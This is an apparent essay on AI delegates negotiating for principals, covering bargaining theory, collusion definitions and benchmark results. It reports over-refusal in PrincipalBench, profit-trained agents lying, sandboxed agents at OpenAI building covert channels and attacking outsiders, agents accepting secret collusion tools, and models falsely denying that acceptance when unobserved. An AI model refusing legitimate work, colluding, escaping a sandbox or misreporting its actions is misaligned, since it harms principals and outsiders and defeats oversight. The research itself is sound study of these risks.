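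Fully efficient trade can also become possible when the parties trade more than one thing. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties and two different assets. If each party owns one asset and the pair is worth more together, fully efficient trade can be possible, because each party will pay extra to complete the pair. It can also be possible if one party owns both assets and they are worth less together than separately, because the owner may be happy to part with one. It is impossible if one party owns both assets and they are worth more together, or if each party owns one and the assets are substitutes. Delivery dates and warranties are not assets in this sense, but the theorem about one object doesn't automatically apply to every negotiation with several issues.

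In the machine example, the bargaining range for the best package is 20 wide, so a moderate amount of bluffing would probably do no harm. If the range were only 2 wide, two loyal delegates could easily lose the deal by bluffing. A failed negotiation is therefore weak evidence of disloyalty.

The theorem also assumes that people lie when they benefit from it, which AI delegates may not do. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) put two AI models in an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so in one, though its bids were usually close. If every AI delegate told the truth regardless of incentives, they could find every worthwhile deal, but a principal could then get a better price by sending a delegate that lies.

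### What a principal authorizes

Principals rarely list everything a delegate may reveal. If the buyer asks for a good deal on price, delivery and warranty, it has presumably authorized its delegate to say which of these matters most, since the delegate can hardly do the job otherwise. That presumption should not extend to revealing the buyer's reservation price.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the information an agent needs to disclose to complete its task from *exploitable information*, which could give the other side an advantage over the principal. Some facts belong in both groups. For example, the seller's delegate may need to know that the buyer values speed highly before offering it, but can then charge more for it.

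For facts like these, it helps to ask what the principal got in return. Revealing a ranking should get the principal a better package, or at least the other side's ranking. Revealing an amount should lead to a trade that leaves the principal a decent share of the gain. Revealing the reservation price is hardest to justify, except when it saves a deal that would otherwise fail. In the sale at 101, the buyer's delegate gave away the most valuable fact it had and got only the other delegate's gratitude, which the buyer can't use.

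Permission to make a concession is also different from permission to announce it. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) advise an agent that may offer up to $50 once if necessary to hold the offer in reserve and keep the cap private. They also advise agents never to make a public offer at the principal's private limit, because the other side can infer from any offer that the principal would accept at least that much.

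### Agents that leak and agents that refuse

Li and Shi's test, PrincipalBench, measures whether AI agents follow such rules. Each agent gets a briefing from its principal that includes some private facts, then talks to another AI model that probes, flatters and pressures it. Li and Shi count six types of failure.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | A car buyer asks for the seller's minimum, and the agent gives it |
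| Capitulation | The buyer threatens to leave, and the agent accepts a price that is too low |
| Posture | The agent remarks that the seller seems keen to sell |
| Authoring | The agent drafts a listing that includes the seller's minimum |
| Moderation | The agent names other witnesses to an incident who expected confidentiality |
| Over-refusal | The agent won't summarize the seller's own notes for the seller |

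An agent who says the seller is keen hasn't disclosed a number, but the buyer will probably push harder. In the machine example, saying "they really need this running soon" could do similar damage.

Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 tasks, with and without special instructions about loyalty. Nine models failed in less than 20% of runs and one failed in 46%. The other three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54% to 75%. These three would have ranked highest on a test of secrecy alone, because they leaked private facts in only 3% of runs, compared with 12% for the nine better models. But they refused legitimate requests in 67% of runs, compared with 14% for the nine.

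Telling the agents to treat the other side as an adversarial stranger had mixed effects. Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25% to 12%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 44% to 76%. Some agents mistook their own principal for the stranger. In a separate set of 12 tasks designed to provoke this mistake, a label identifying the speaker reduced refusals from nine to three.

Li and Shi also trained smaller models to be more loyal, but every version that improved on either leaking or refusing got worse on the other. Neither more data nor reinforcement learning helped, and they concluded that the trade-off is a structural limit. The other party in their tests was always an AI model, and a skilled human might extract more information.

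Huang and colleagues have since weakened that conclusion. They trained small models on negotiations, complaints and similar tasks. After each reply, another model with no access to the private facts tried to guess them. The reward increased with progress on the task and decreased with how much the other model could guess. In other exercises, the trained model had to make decisions for its principal while resisting fabricated endorsements and false urgency. The table shows each measure before and after training, in percent.

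| Model | Leakage | Progress on the task | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7 → 19.0 | 52.5 → 59.5 | 53.7 → 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 → 5.6 | 58.1 → 62.8 | 58.6 → 71.3 |
| Marin-8B | 56.6 → 13.0 | 51.5 → 62.5 | 51.6 → 80.5 |

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 had a leak rate of 11.3% without this training and scored 65.8% for progress. On PrincipalBench, training reduced the Qwen model's leaks from 12.0% to 10.2% of runs and its wrongful refusals from 41.7% to 11.1%. A larger model that Li and Shi had trained leaked in 12.0% of runs and refused in 29.6%, so the limit they found was at least partly due to their methods.

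The negotiator's dilemma is harder than these tasks. Huang and colleagues designed their benchmark so that the agent never needs the exploitable facts to complete the task, which means it can keep quiet about them without harming its principal. The trained agents' remaining leaks came mostly from adding a supporting fact that nobody had asked for, a bad habit that training can reduce. The buyer's delegate in the machine example, by contrast, must decide how much to say about a fact that could either improve the deal or raise the price.

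### Lying and trust

Huang and colleagues treat truthfulness and legal duties to disclose as limits on loyalty, so a loyal agent may decline to name its principal's maximum but may not claim a lower one. They checked samples of 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training.

Agents trained only for profit do not respect this limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least the seller's. Depending on the setup, both agents, only one, or neither knew the other's reservation price. The buyer's and seller's price ranges never overlapped, so a deal was always worthwhile and the Myerson–Satterthwaite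 theorem did not apply.

An AI judge rated agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete candour), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. Agents who knew both sides' reservation prices averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when the other side knew only its own. In one exchange, a seller with a reservation price of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The less-informed agents were slightly too trusting on average.

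The misleading agents still got the worse deals. When the seller knew both prices, including the most the buyer would pay, and the buyer knew only its own, the buyer got between 58% and 70% of the available gain, depending on the model. When neither side knew the other's price, the buyer got only 40% to 53%. Sellers also did better when only the buyer knew both prices.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that not knowing the other side's reservation price made agents bargain more aggressively. In about two thirds of negotiations, the agent without this information opened with an offer beyond that price. The better-informed agent made a more moderate opening offer and conceded more, perhaps because it knew a deal was possible.

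A principal would be unwise to rely on this, because the same model always played both sides and training quickly removed the softness. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit, it got better prices and became less honest. In one version, a trained seller that knew the buyer's limit sold above it on average, so the buyer lost money by trading. When trained agents faced each other, they closed fewer deals and wasted up to 14% of the available gain.

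Li and Shi point to a similar problem in a commercial model. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, and found that this training contributed to dishonesty. The company dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. Developers may therefore struggle to produce a delegate that both guards its principal's secrets well and never lies about them.

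### Telling a neutral party

The delegates or their principals can instead confide in a third party who promises not to pass the information on. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested an AI model in this role, using Raiffa's idea of improving a deal after the two sides have agreed on it.

Yang and Nyarko argue that it is safer to disclose information after a deal is reached. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the price is open, because the seller could use it to charge more. After the deal, the buyer can reveal the deadline, since the seller can't raise the price without the buyer's consent. They cite an auction experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang in which suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred for a project. When that location was also the cheapest for the suppliers, 42% of bidders recommended it before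 the auction, but 94% of the winners did afterwards.

In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko ran their own experiment, in which 344 people negotiated in pairs over a fictional web domain. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake and a small business owner wanted it. Half of the participants, the control group, kept whatever deal they made. In the other group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately for three minutes after they had agreed. It had access to the deal and the transcript of the negotiation, but not to the participants' confidential instructions unless they shared them. It then proposed a new deal, which took effect only if both sides accepted it.

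Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposed price matched the original price in 73 pairs and was slightly better for the buyer in the other two. Every proposal added other terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer, while only 12 of the 75 original deals included any. Participants in this group rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and also thought their deals were fairer.

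Earlier software did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals missed joint gains improved the deal afterwards. That software relied on preferences people had entered before negotiating, and they had to reopen talks to change anything. A short interview and a ready-made proposal require much less effort.

The value created by the new terms is harder to measure. Yang and Nyarko interpret the high acceptance rate as a sign that the system routinely found Pareto improvements. But they didn't score the deals, and the participants knew from the start that the system would look for "win-win improvements". Some may have accepted harmless extra terms because an apparently neutral expert had suggested them. The control group had no interview, so the attention from being interviewed may have been enough to make people more satisfied. The experiment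 also used only one scenario, with a bonus of at most $3.

The existing deal protects only what each side already has. Suppose the buyer and the seller of the machine have signed the draft, and a neutral party proposes fast delivery without the warranty at the old price of 88. The buyer would get 24 and the seller 14. But if the seller guesses how much the buyer wants speed, it can hold out for 96, which would leave the buyer with 16 and the seller with 22. The buyer can't end up below its original 15, but the two sides can bluff over how to split the combined gain of 14 from the better package. They can also lie to the neutral party about what they want.

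The neutral party may have interests of its own. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company cannot be loyal to its users when it also owes a duty to its shareholders. Another legal scholar, Andrew Tuch, replies that the law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that Khan and Pozen confuse a company's duties with those of its managers. Yang and Nyarko think the objection has less force against a system that serves two people in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information. A commercial service might not meet that description. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example with values from $0 to $100, a broker who maximizes its own profit arranges a sale only if the buyer's value is at least $50 higher than the seller's, twice the $25 gap required under the best procedure for the two sides.

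Yang and Nyarko's participants were also negotiating for themselves, so they would live with the terms they accepted. Two delegates who had traded favours could reject an improvement that would embarrass them, or accept new terms that did nothing for their principals. A neutral party that wants to help the principals should therefore interview them directly and let them decide whether to accept a proposal.

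## What makes an exchange between delegates collusive

Suppose the delegates find the best package for the machine, fast delivery without the warranty, and then send the payment through a brokerage. The buyer pays 104, the seller receives 80, and the brokerage keeps the other 24. It does nothing that either principal needs, but it steers new clients to delegates who use it. The buyer gets

112 − 104 = 8

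and the seller gets

80 − 74 = 6

Their alternatives to agreement are worth 10 and 8, so both would have done better by walking away. The same package at 90, with no brokerage, would have given them 22 and 16.

The delegates may have negotiated very well apart from the fee, but they were greedy in setting it. With a smaller fee of 18, the buyer could have paid 101 and the seller could have received 83. The principals would then have gained 11 and 9 compared with walking away, and both delegates could have truthfully reported a gain. A useful definition of collusion has to cover both the fee they took and the smaller one, without condemning the honest trading that came before it.

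### Definitions from economics and computer science

Economists usually start from a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. A principal employs an agent and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The supervisor and the agent can make a *side contract*, an exchange of promises that can depend on anything they both observe. Tirole assumed that writing one costs them nothing and that both will keep to it. Itoh explains in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (1991) that the principal then ends up with less because the two can manipulate the information it receives. The principal would ban side contracts if it could, perhaps by ignoring the supervisor and relying on rigid rules.

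In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) describe a side contract that fixes how hard one agent will work, what both agents will tell the principal, and how much money will pass between them after a success or a failure. For two delegates, the equivalent would be the terms they will accept, what they will tell their principals, and what favours they will receive. In the fee deal, they agree to use the brokerage, tell their principals that such fees are customary, and collect the referrals. Tirole's model has only one principal, whereas two delegates can betray both of their principals, or betray one to benefit the other.

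In 2023, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a definition that needs no contract. They compare two ways in which everyone involved might behave, π and π′. If U is a party's expected payoff, then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π when

U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder

U(π′) < U(π) for every victim

Collusion requires at least two colluders and at least one victim, and nobody can be both. *Strong collusion* also requires both π and π′ to be Nash equilibria, which means no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

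When the principals are the victims, the colluders are the two delegates, π is loyal bargaining, and π′ is what the delegates actually did. If loyal delegates would have settled at 90, the fee deal lowers the buyer's payoff from 22 to 8 and the seller's from 16 to 6, while both delegates gain referrals. The deal is also strong collusion if neither delegate would gain by backing out of it alone, so that nobody has to enforce it, and if neither would have gained by departing alone from loyal bargaining.

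Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, study teams of AI agents that are supposed to pursue one shared objective, such as allocating hospital patients. Write F for how well the team achieves that objective, x* for the outcome of normal operation, and x′ for the outcome when a group of at least two agents departs from it. The group is Δ-collusive, for some Δ above zero, if

F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ

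The obvious shared objective for a buyer and a seller is the deal's combined value to them. The best package is worth 38, and the fee deal leaves them 14, which is 24 less.

But the total doesn't depend on the price, which is what the two principals disagree about. Suppose the seller's delegate promises the buyer's delegate a job in return for a price of 101. The buyer gets 11, which is 11 less than at a price of 90, and the seller gets 27. The total is still 38, so looking for a drop in the total would miss the collusion. With two principals, the drop has to be calculated separately for each.

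The choice of x* matters too. If x* is the best possible outcome, the clumsy draft from the start of the example also shows a drop, of 14, even though its delegates may only have been incompetent. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by setting x* to the outcome the same agents produce when they do not collude, so clumsy delegates are compared with their own non-collusive results.

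### Which conditions collusion needs

Foxabbott and colleagues' inequalities can hold even when the delegates have had no contact. Suppose each delegate separately decides to skip its preparation and take the first tolerable offer. Both delegates do less work and both principals lose, so this counts as weak collusion, even though each delegate is just being lazy. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, therefore define collusion as agents communicating and taking actions that an outside party, such as the system's operator, considers harmful and that they would not have taken without the communication.

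Communication here includes watching what others do. Anthropic's AI sellers, for example, used public listings to match one another's prices after losing their private channels. Delegates can coordinate without colluding, as those who swapped the warranty for speed did.

Delegates can collude without secrecy. They could list the 24 in the contract as a brokerage fee, and the principals might sign because they suppose such fees are normal. Foxabbott and colleagues leave secret agreement out of their definition because the victims lose just as much when the agreement is open. Secrecy doesn't prove collusion either, since a loyal delegate hides its principal's reservation price, and two loyal delegates might privately agree to skip the opening bluffs. Still, delegates who hide a term from their own principals have probably guessed that the principals would object, so secrecy is reasonable grounds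 for suspicion.

Loyal delegates often gain from a deal, as do salespeople on commission and the cooperative lawyers whose clients pay extra for their reputation. But disloyal delegates may gain nothing, especially if they are AI models. An AI seller that goes easy on "a fellow Claude", and is treated the same way in return, gives away its principal's money without getting anything it can use. Rose and colleagues doubt that language models have coherent preferences. They point to an incident at OpenAI in which agents confined to sandboxes exploited a software flaw to build their own communication channels, then coordinated attacks on outside parties. The attacks harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but it isn't clear that any agent was better off.

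Intent is harder to deal with. Foxabbott and colleagues leave it out of their definition because they don't want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. Rose and colleagues object that the definition still relies on intent because it gives every agent a payoff. That seems overstated, since an outsider can work out what a delegate gains without assuming that the delegate was aiming for it.

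But a definition that ignores intent would treat some honest mistakes as collusion. Suppose two loyal delegates both mistakenly believe that the payment won't be safe without the brokerage. They coordinate, and their principals end up with 8 and 6. The delegates have made a shared mistake, and their principals mainly need more competent delegates.

One way around the problem is to ask what the delegates' choice depended on. If they would have dropped the brokerage as soon as it stopped sending them clients, then the fee was payment for the referrals, whatever the delegates were thinking. Rose and colleagues' third condition also depends on a counterfactual, namely what an agent would have done if a message had never reached it. In their own work they use correlation instead, because an investigator often can't rerun events. Rerunning them is sometimes possible with AI delegates, since someone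 who has the model and the original instructions can repeat the negotiation without the referrals.

Delegates can also intend to collude without harming their principals. Nakamura and colleagues found what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose harmless actions. Two delegates who discuss the brokerage and never use it have given their principals a reason to worry, but haven't harmed them.

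Principals are often harmed without collusion, as the draft shows. More rarely, delegates collude without harming a principal. Suppose the buyer's delegate agrees, in return for a favour, not to ask any other firm for a bid, and it later turns out that every other firm would have charged more. The buyer lost nothing, but the agreement was still collusive because, when the delegates made it, they reduced the buyer's chance of a good price for reasons unrelated to the buyer's interests.

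So *collusion against principals* is coordination in which delegates knowingly accept worse prospects for one or both principals for the sake of something else. "Knowingly" need only mean that the delegates' choices would change with the facts in the way just described. Secrecy, a gain to the delegates and a measurable loss are all evidence of collusion, and the fee deal has all three.

### Side agreements that help a principal

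In Tirole's model, the principal would ban side contracts. Within a few years, other economists found conditions under which a principal should welcome them. The main results are in a 1990 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom and in work Itoh published in 1993. Itoh's earlier paper explains the logic of both.

A principal employs two workers and can't see how hard they work, so it pays them by results, which depend partly on luck. The workers dislike risk, so the principal has to pay them extra to bear it. It can reduce the risk by paying each worker partly for the other's results, because the two workers' luck is independent and tends to average out. Normally this would weaken their incentives, since each would receive only part of the reward for their own effort. But if the workers can watch each other, they can agree to work hard and hold each other to it. The principal then gets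 the same effort and pays the workers less for bearing risk.

If both workers face the same luck, such as a bad year for the whole industry, the principal does better to pay each worker for outperforming the other, which cancels out the luck they share. Side contracts ruin this method, because the workers can agree that neither will work hard.

The better method depends on the correlation ρ between the two workers' luck. With identical workers and equally strong incentives, the cost of risk is proportional to 1 − ρ² when the principal compares the workers, and to (1 + ρ)/2 when it pays them as a team and lets them make side contracts. Team pay is cheaper if ρ is below one half. Compared with the first method, it halves the cost of risk when the workers' luck is uncorrelated, and raises it to two and a half times as much when ρ is 0.8.

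For side contracts to benefit the principal, the workers must also be able to see something about each other that the principal can't. Itoh notes that if workers who could watch each other never colluded, the principal could in theory do better still by asking each to report on the other. Side contracts therefore look good compared with ordinary incentive pay, but perhaps less good compared with an ideal reporting scheme.

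Baliga and Sjöström show why such reporting schemes tend to fail. In their model, an architect draws a blueprint and a builder works from it. The builder can tell from the blueprint whether the architect worked hard, but the owner sees only whether the project succeeds. Suppose hard work costs each of them 1, and the chance of success is 0.8 if both work hard, 0.4 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. If they can't observe each other, the owner has to promise each of them 2.5 for a success, because an extra 0.4 chance of 2.5 is just worth an effort of 1. The expected cost to the owner is

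0.8 × (2.5 + 2.5) = 4

The owner could instead ask the builder whether the architect worked hard, and pay the architect only after a good report. A payment of 1.25 for a success would then be enough for the architect, and the expected cost would fall to

0.8 × (2.5 + 1.25) = 3

But an architect who has shirked can bribe the builder to give a good report. The builder's pay doesn't depend on the report, so the builder has no reason to refuse.

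A better solution is to pay the builder 3.75 for a success and let the builder hire the architect. The builder promises the architect 1.25 of this if the blueprint is good, and the remaining 2.5 is just enough to keep the builder working hard as well. The owner again pays 3 on average and doesn't need a report from anyone. This can fail if the architect's effort is expensive or makes little difference, because a builder who receives only part of the project's value will then be tempted to save money on the blueprint.

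Delegates also see things their principals can't, such as whether the other delegate has prepared. They could privately agree that each will bring a full costing of every package to the first meeting, and that either may refuse to start if the other arrives without one. Both principals would probably gain. The comparison with Itoh's workers is imperfect, because the workers serve the same principal, while the buyer and the seller want different prices. It supports private agreements to work hard at finding the best package, but not agreements to go easy on the price.

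### Kickbacks that increase effort

Even a secret payment to a delegate can sometimes help the principal. *Managing Relational Contracts* (Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis, 2018) models a manager who buys from a supplier on a principal's behalf. The manager promises to pay extra for high quality, but no court can enforce the promise because quality is too hard to specify in a contract. Once the supplier has done the work, the manager may be tempted not to pay, and a supplier who expects this won't make the effort.

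A kickback can make a manager's promise to pay a supplier credible. Suppose the manager receives a tenth of the firm's profit and has promised a bonus of 10 for high quality. If the manager refused to pay, the manager would keep 1 and the principal 9. But if the supplier will return 2 to the manager after receiving the bonus, the manager would lose 2 by refusing and save only 1. The supplier can then trust the promise and has a reason to do good work. Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis cite a study of informal payments in an Asian country, which found that kickbacks were paid only after all the contract payments.

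A closer relationship between the manager and the supplier improves quality at first but eventually makes it worse. When the two value their future dealings highly, the manager can trust the supplier to return a much larger sum, say 6. The manager then gains by paying the bonus whatever the quality, since it costs the manager 1 and brings in 6. The supplier keeps 4 and the principal loses 9. The manager and the supplier can still reward good work by adjusting the kickback, but better quality no longer gets them a higher price from the principal, so they settle for lower quality.

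The principal can protect itself by limiting the price the manager may pay, though this also limits the reward for quality. If trust is easy to establish, the principal does better to deal with the supplier directly. It benefits from a corruptible manager only where promises are otherwise hard to believe.

Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis illustrate both sides of their argument with a real case. In 2006, the American clothing retailer Aéropostale accused a senior manager, Christopher Finazzo, of taking more than $25 million in kickbacks from a supplier, South Bay, and paying it inflated prices in return. Finazzo replied that South Bay offered better quality and adapted to the company's needs. He was convicted of fraud in 2013. In 2017, an appeals court ordered a new calculation of what he owed, and one judge reasoned that Aéropostale might not have lost any money, because the relationship could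 have allowed South Bay to afford kickbacks even while charging ordinary prices.

Whether Finazzo deceived his employer and whether he cost it money are separate questions. But South Bay's delays in 2005 and 2006 had cost Aéropostale about $1.8 million in lost sales, and when a colleague suggested asking for discounts as compensation, Finazzo refused. That looks much more like the second stage of the model than the first. The fee of 24 in the machine example is even harder to justify, because the brokerage receives it whether or not the machine is any good.

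### Collusion and extortion

Delegates sometimes join a side agreement because they are afraid to refuse. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, model this possibility with a supervisor who knows something about an agent's costs. They call collusion "weak", in a different sense from Foxabbott and colleagues, if either party can refuse the side contract and both then act independently, as though nobody had proposed it. Neither can lose from such a proposal, and it goes ahead only if both expect to gain.

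Under *extortion*, one party can commit to sending the principal a damaging report if the other refuses its proposal, so refusing is worse than never having received the proposal. A supervisor with less bargaining power than the agent is then worthless to the principal, because the agent can take everything the supervisor would have gained and dictate the supervisor's reports. Under weak collusion, the principal does equally well whichever party has more bargaining power.

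Mookherjee and Tsumagari think this helps explain two successful reforms. An experiment in India assigned pollution auditors to some firms at random instead of letting the firms choose their own. The auditors reported more pollution, and the firms polluted less. When Italy began assigning town auditors at random instead of letting mayors appoint them, property tax collections and budget surpluses rose. Both reforms weakened the party under inspection, which should have made no difference if collusion were always weak.

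In the machine example, the buyer's delegate could demand that the two delegates use the brokerage, and threaten otherwise to tell the seller that its delegate had leaked its reservation price. The seller's delegate might agree even if it received no referrals and disliked the arrangement, and the seller would still end up with 6. If the two delegates were the only possible colluders, Foxabbott and colleagues' definition would miss this case, because it requires every colluder to gain and only the buyer's delegate would. A marketplace in which delegates rate each other would let any of them make this kind of threat, so principals should be slow to replace a delegate because of what the other side says about it.

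### One disloyal delegate

A delegate can also betray its principal without help. In the earlier sale at 101, if the buyer's delegate agreed to the price because it wanted to finish by Friday, it was disloyal, but the seller's delegate did nothing wrong by accepting. If it agreed because the seller's delegate had promised it a job, the two colluded against the buyer. Compared with a price of 90, the seller gained 11 from this collusion, whether or not the seller knew about it.

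The price is the same in both cases, but the buyer should respond differently. If only the buyer's delegate was disloyal, a new delegate could deal with the same seller. If the two delegates colluded, the buyer also has reason to distrust the seller's delegate, and perhaps the seller.

### Deals that harm outsiders

In ordinary usage, collusion mostly means the kind of conduct that *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) describes, in which companies fix prices, rig bids or divide markets to raise their profits at the expense of competition and consumers. Delegates who arrange such a cartel, like the AI sellers that agreed on price floors, don't betray the people who sent them, even if they break the law.

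A deal that harms outsiders can look exactly like a joint gain. Suppose the seller promises not to supply the same machine to the buyer's competitors. The promise is worth 10 to the buyer, which can now charge its customers more, and costs the seller 4 in lost sales, so the total rises from 38 to 44. Someone who saw only the two principals' figures could not tell this apart from an improvement like fast delivery, but part of the buyer's gain comes from the higher prices its customers pay.

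Bazerman calls this "parasitic value creation". The Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking* gives his example of the drug company Merck, which sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation. Merck kept making the drugs under contract, and Ovation raised their prices at least tenfold. Merck could have raised the prices itself, but the sale apparently let both companies profit while sparing Merck the bad publicity.

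Bazerman and three colleagues ran an experiment modelled on this sale. Participants judged a direct price increase more harshly than a much larger increase that followed a sale to another company. Only people who could compare the two saw the increase after the sale as a problem. Outsiders may therefore fail to object to a harmful deal even when its terms are public.

The Program on Negotiation advises negotiators to consider everyone a deal affects and to go ahead if it creates net value for society. The exclusive supply promise would fail that test if customers and competitors together lost more than 6. The test is a sensible start, but a deal can pass it and still seriously harm a few people. It also doesn't establish whether the delegates were loyal. A principal's approval can show that nobody colluded against that principal, but the principal can't approve the deal on behalf of cancer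 patients.

### AI agents and secret tools

The most direct evidence on whether AI agents accept offers to collude comes from games in which collusion hurts other players. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) placed AI models in two four-player games. One was a card game based on bluffing. In the other, players collected apples and had to keep a river clean so that more would grow. An agent could accept a secret tool, which was either a private channel to one other player or a set of hints for the two of them. The tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed, and refusing carried no penalty.

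Zeng and Rudzicz first told the agents that the tools were secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. The researchers then removed the statements about unfairness without changing the tools. The table shows how often the two models that had refused, and four newer ones, accepted, in percent.

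| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Wording could also lower acceptance. When the offer explicitly raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models in the original twelve fell to between 0% and 16%.

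An agent that accepts a neutrally worded tool may reasonably assume that the game allows it, so the neutral columns are weaker evidence of bad character than they look. But the first two models in the table weren't accepting everything, since they took harmless tools offered in the same neutral wording at most 37% of the time. Someone recruiting a delegate into a side agreement also has no reason to call it unfair, so a test that always labels the offer "unfair" will make some delegates look safer than they are.

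Agents did real damage when they used the tools, though Zeng and Rudzicz tested this only with four small models. In the bluffing game, the partners used the private channel to show each other their cards and promise not to challenge each other's bluffs. Their rate of challenging other players' claims fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80. The other players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06.

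But the victims were rival players. The agents had no principals, and a person who had sent one to win the game might have been pleased that it found a secret partner. The experiment therefore shows that many models will join a secret arrangement against their competitors. To find out whether they would also betray a client, the experimenters would have to give each agent a principal with its own payoff and offer the agent a secret deal that lowers that payoff.

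Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. The questioner could check the record in some runs and would see only the agent's public report in others. Claude Opus 5 always admitted having accepted one. Both GPT models sometimes denied having accepted a collusive tool when the questioner couldn't check. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time in that situation, and usually denied having accepted fair tools too, so its false reports weren't specific to collusion. These results give principals a reason to check the record of what a delegate agreed to before relying on the delegate's own account.

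## What each principal would want if fully informed

Principals can be wrong about what is good for them, which makes it harder to say whether a delegate has served them well. Suppose the manager who briefs the delegate for the buyer of the machine believes that the extended warranty is worth 15 to the buyer. It is still worth 3, because the factory's own mechanics can repair nearly anything that goes wrong, but the manager doesn't know that. The manager therefore prefers the draft to the improved deal, which has fast delivery and no warranty at a price of 90.

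| | The draft | The improved deal |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer thinks it gains | 100 + 15 − 88 = 27 | 112 − 90 = 22 |
| What the buyer really gains | 100 + 3 − 88 = 15 | 112 − 90 = 22 |

The usual ways of checking a delegate's work all favour the draft, because the buyer would have asked for something like it, would sign it, and would be pleased with it afterwards. Only the buyer's *fully informed preference* favours the improved deal. That preference is what the buyer would choose if it knew the relevant facts about the deal, the options and the delegates' conduct. Without those facts, the buyer could be pleased with a disloyal delegate who brought back the draft and would complain about the missing warranty to a loyal one who brought back the improved deal.

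### Instructions

An obedient delegate carries the principal's mistakes into the deal. Suppose the delegates have already agreed on fast delivery at 90, and the buyer then tells its delegate to pay up to 15 more for the warranty. The delegate gets it for 12. The buyer thinks it has gained another 3, but it has paid 12 for something worth 3, and its real gain from the deal has fallen from 22 to

115 − 102 = 13

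The seller is 3 better off, since the warranty costs it 9. The delegate did exactly what the buyer asked and even got a discount.

Instructions can also be incomplete. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it a bit uncanny that the agent had judged his taste so accurately from a short interview. There is no sign that the agent disobeyed him, but it apparently didn't know he already had the snowboard, which would affect how much he wanted another.

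Sometimes a delegate follows an instruction without changing the result. One employee told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to come across as nice. Anthropic found that agents with aggressive instructions were not significantly more likely to sell an item and did not pay significantly less when buying. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance. The agents did follow instructions. Rowan had asked for one that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept this up while haggling over the folding bike.

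A principal may care about more than the price, as the employee who wanted to seem nice did. If his agent sold a lamp to a colleague for $3 less than it could have, he might have preferred that result even if he had known all the facts. Nobody could tell from the price alone whether his agent had served him badly.

### Satisfaction afterwards

*Project Deal* also tested whether principals notice when their delegates do badly. In the two runs that mixed models, people with Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than people with Haiku and completed about two more deals. When Opus was selling a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and let the buyer talk it down to $35. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, although the goods in the two groups were not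 all the same.

The employees barely noticed any of this. They gave the two models almost identical fairness ratings, and they were only about 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance would produce more than a third of the time. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

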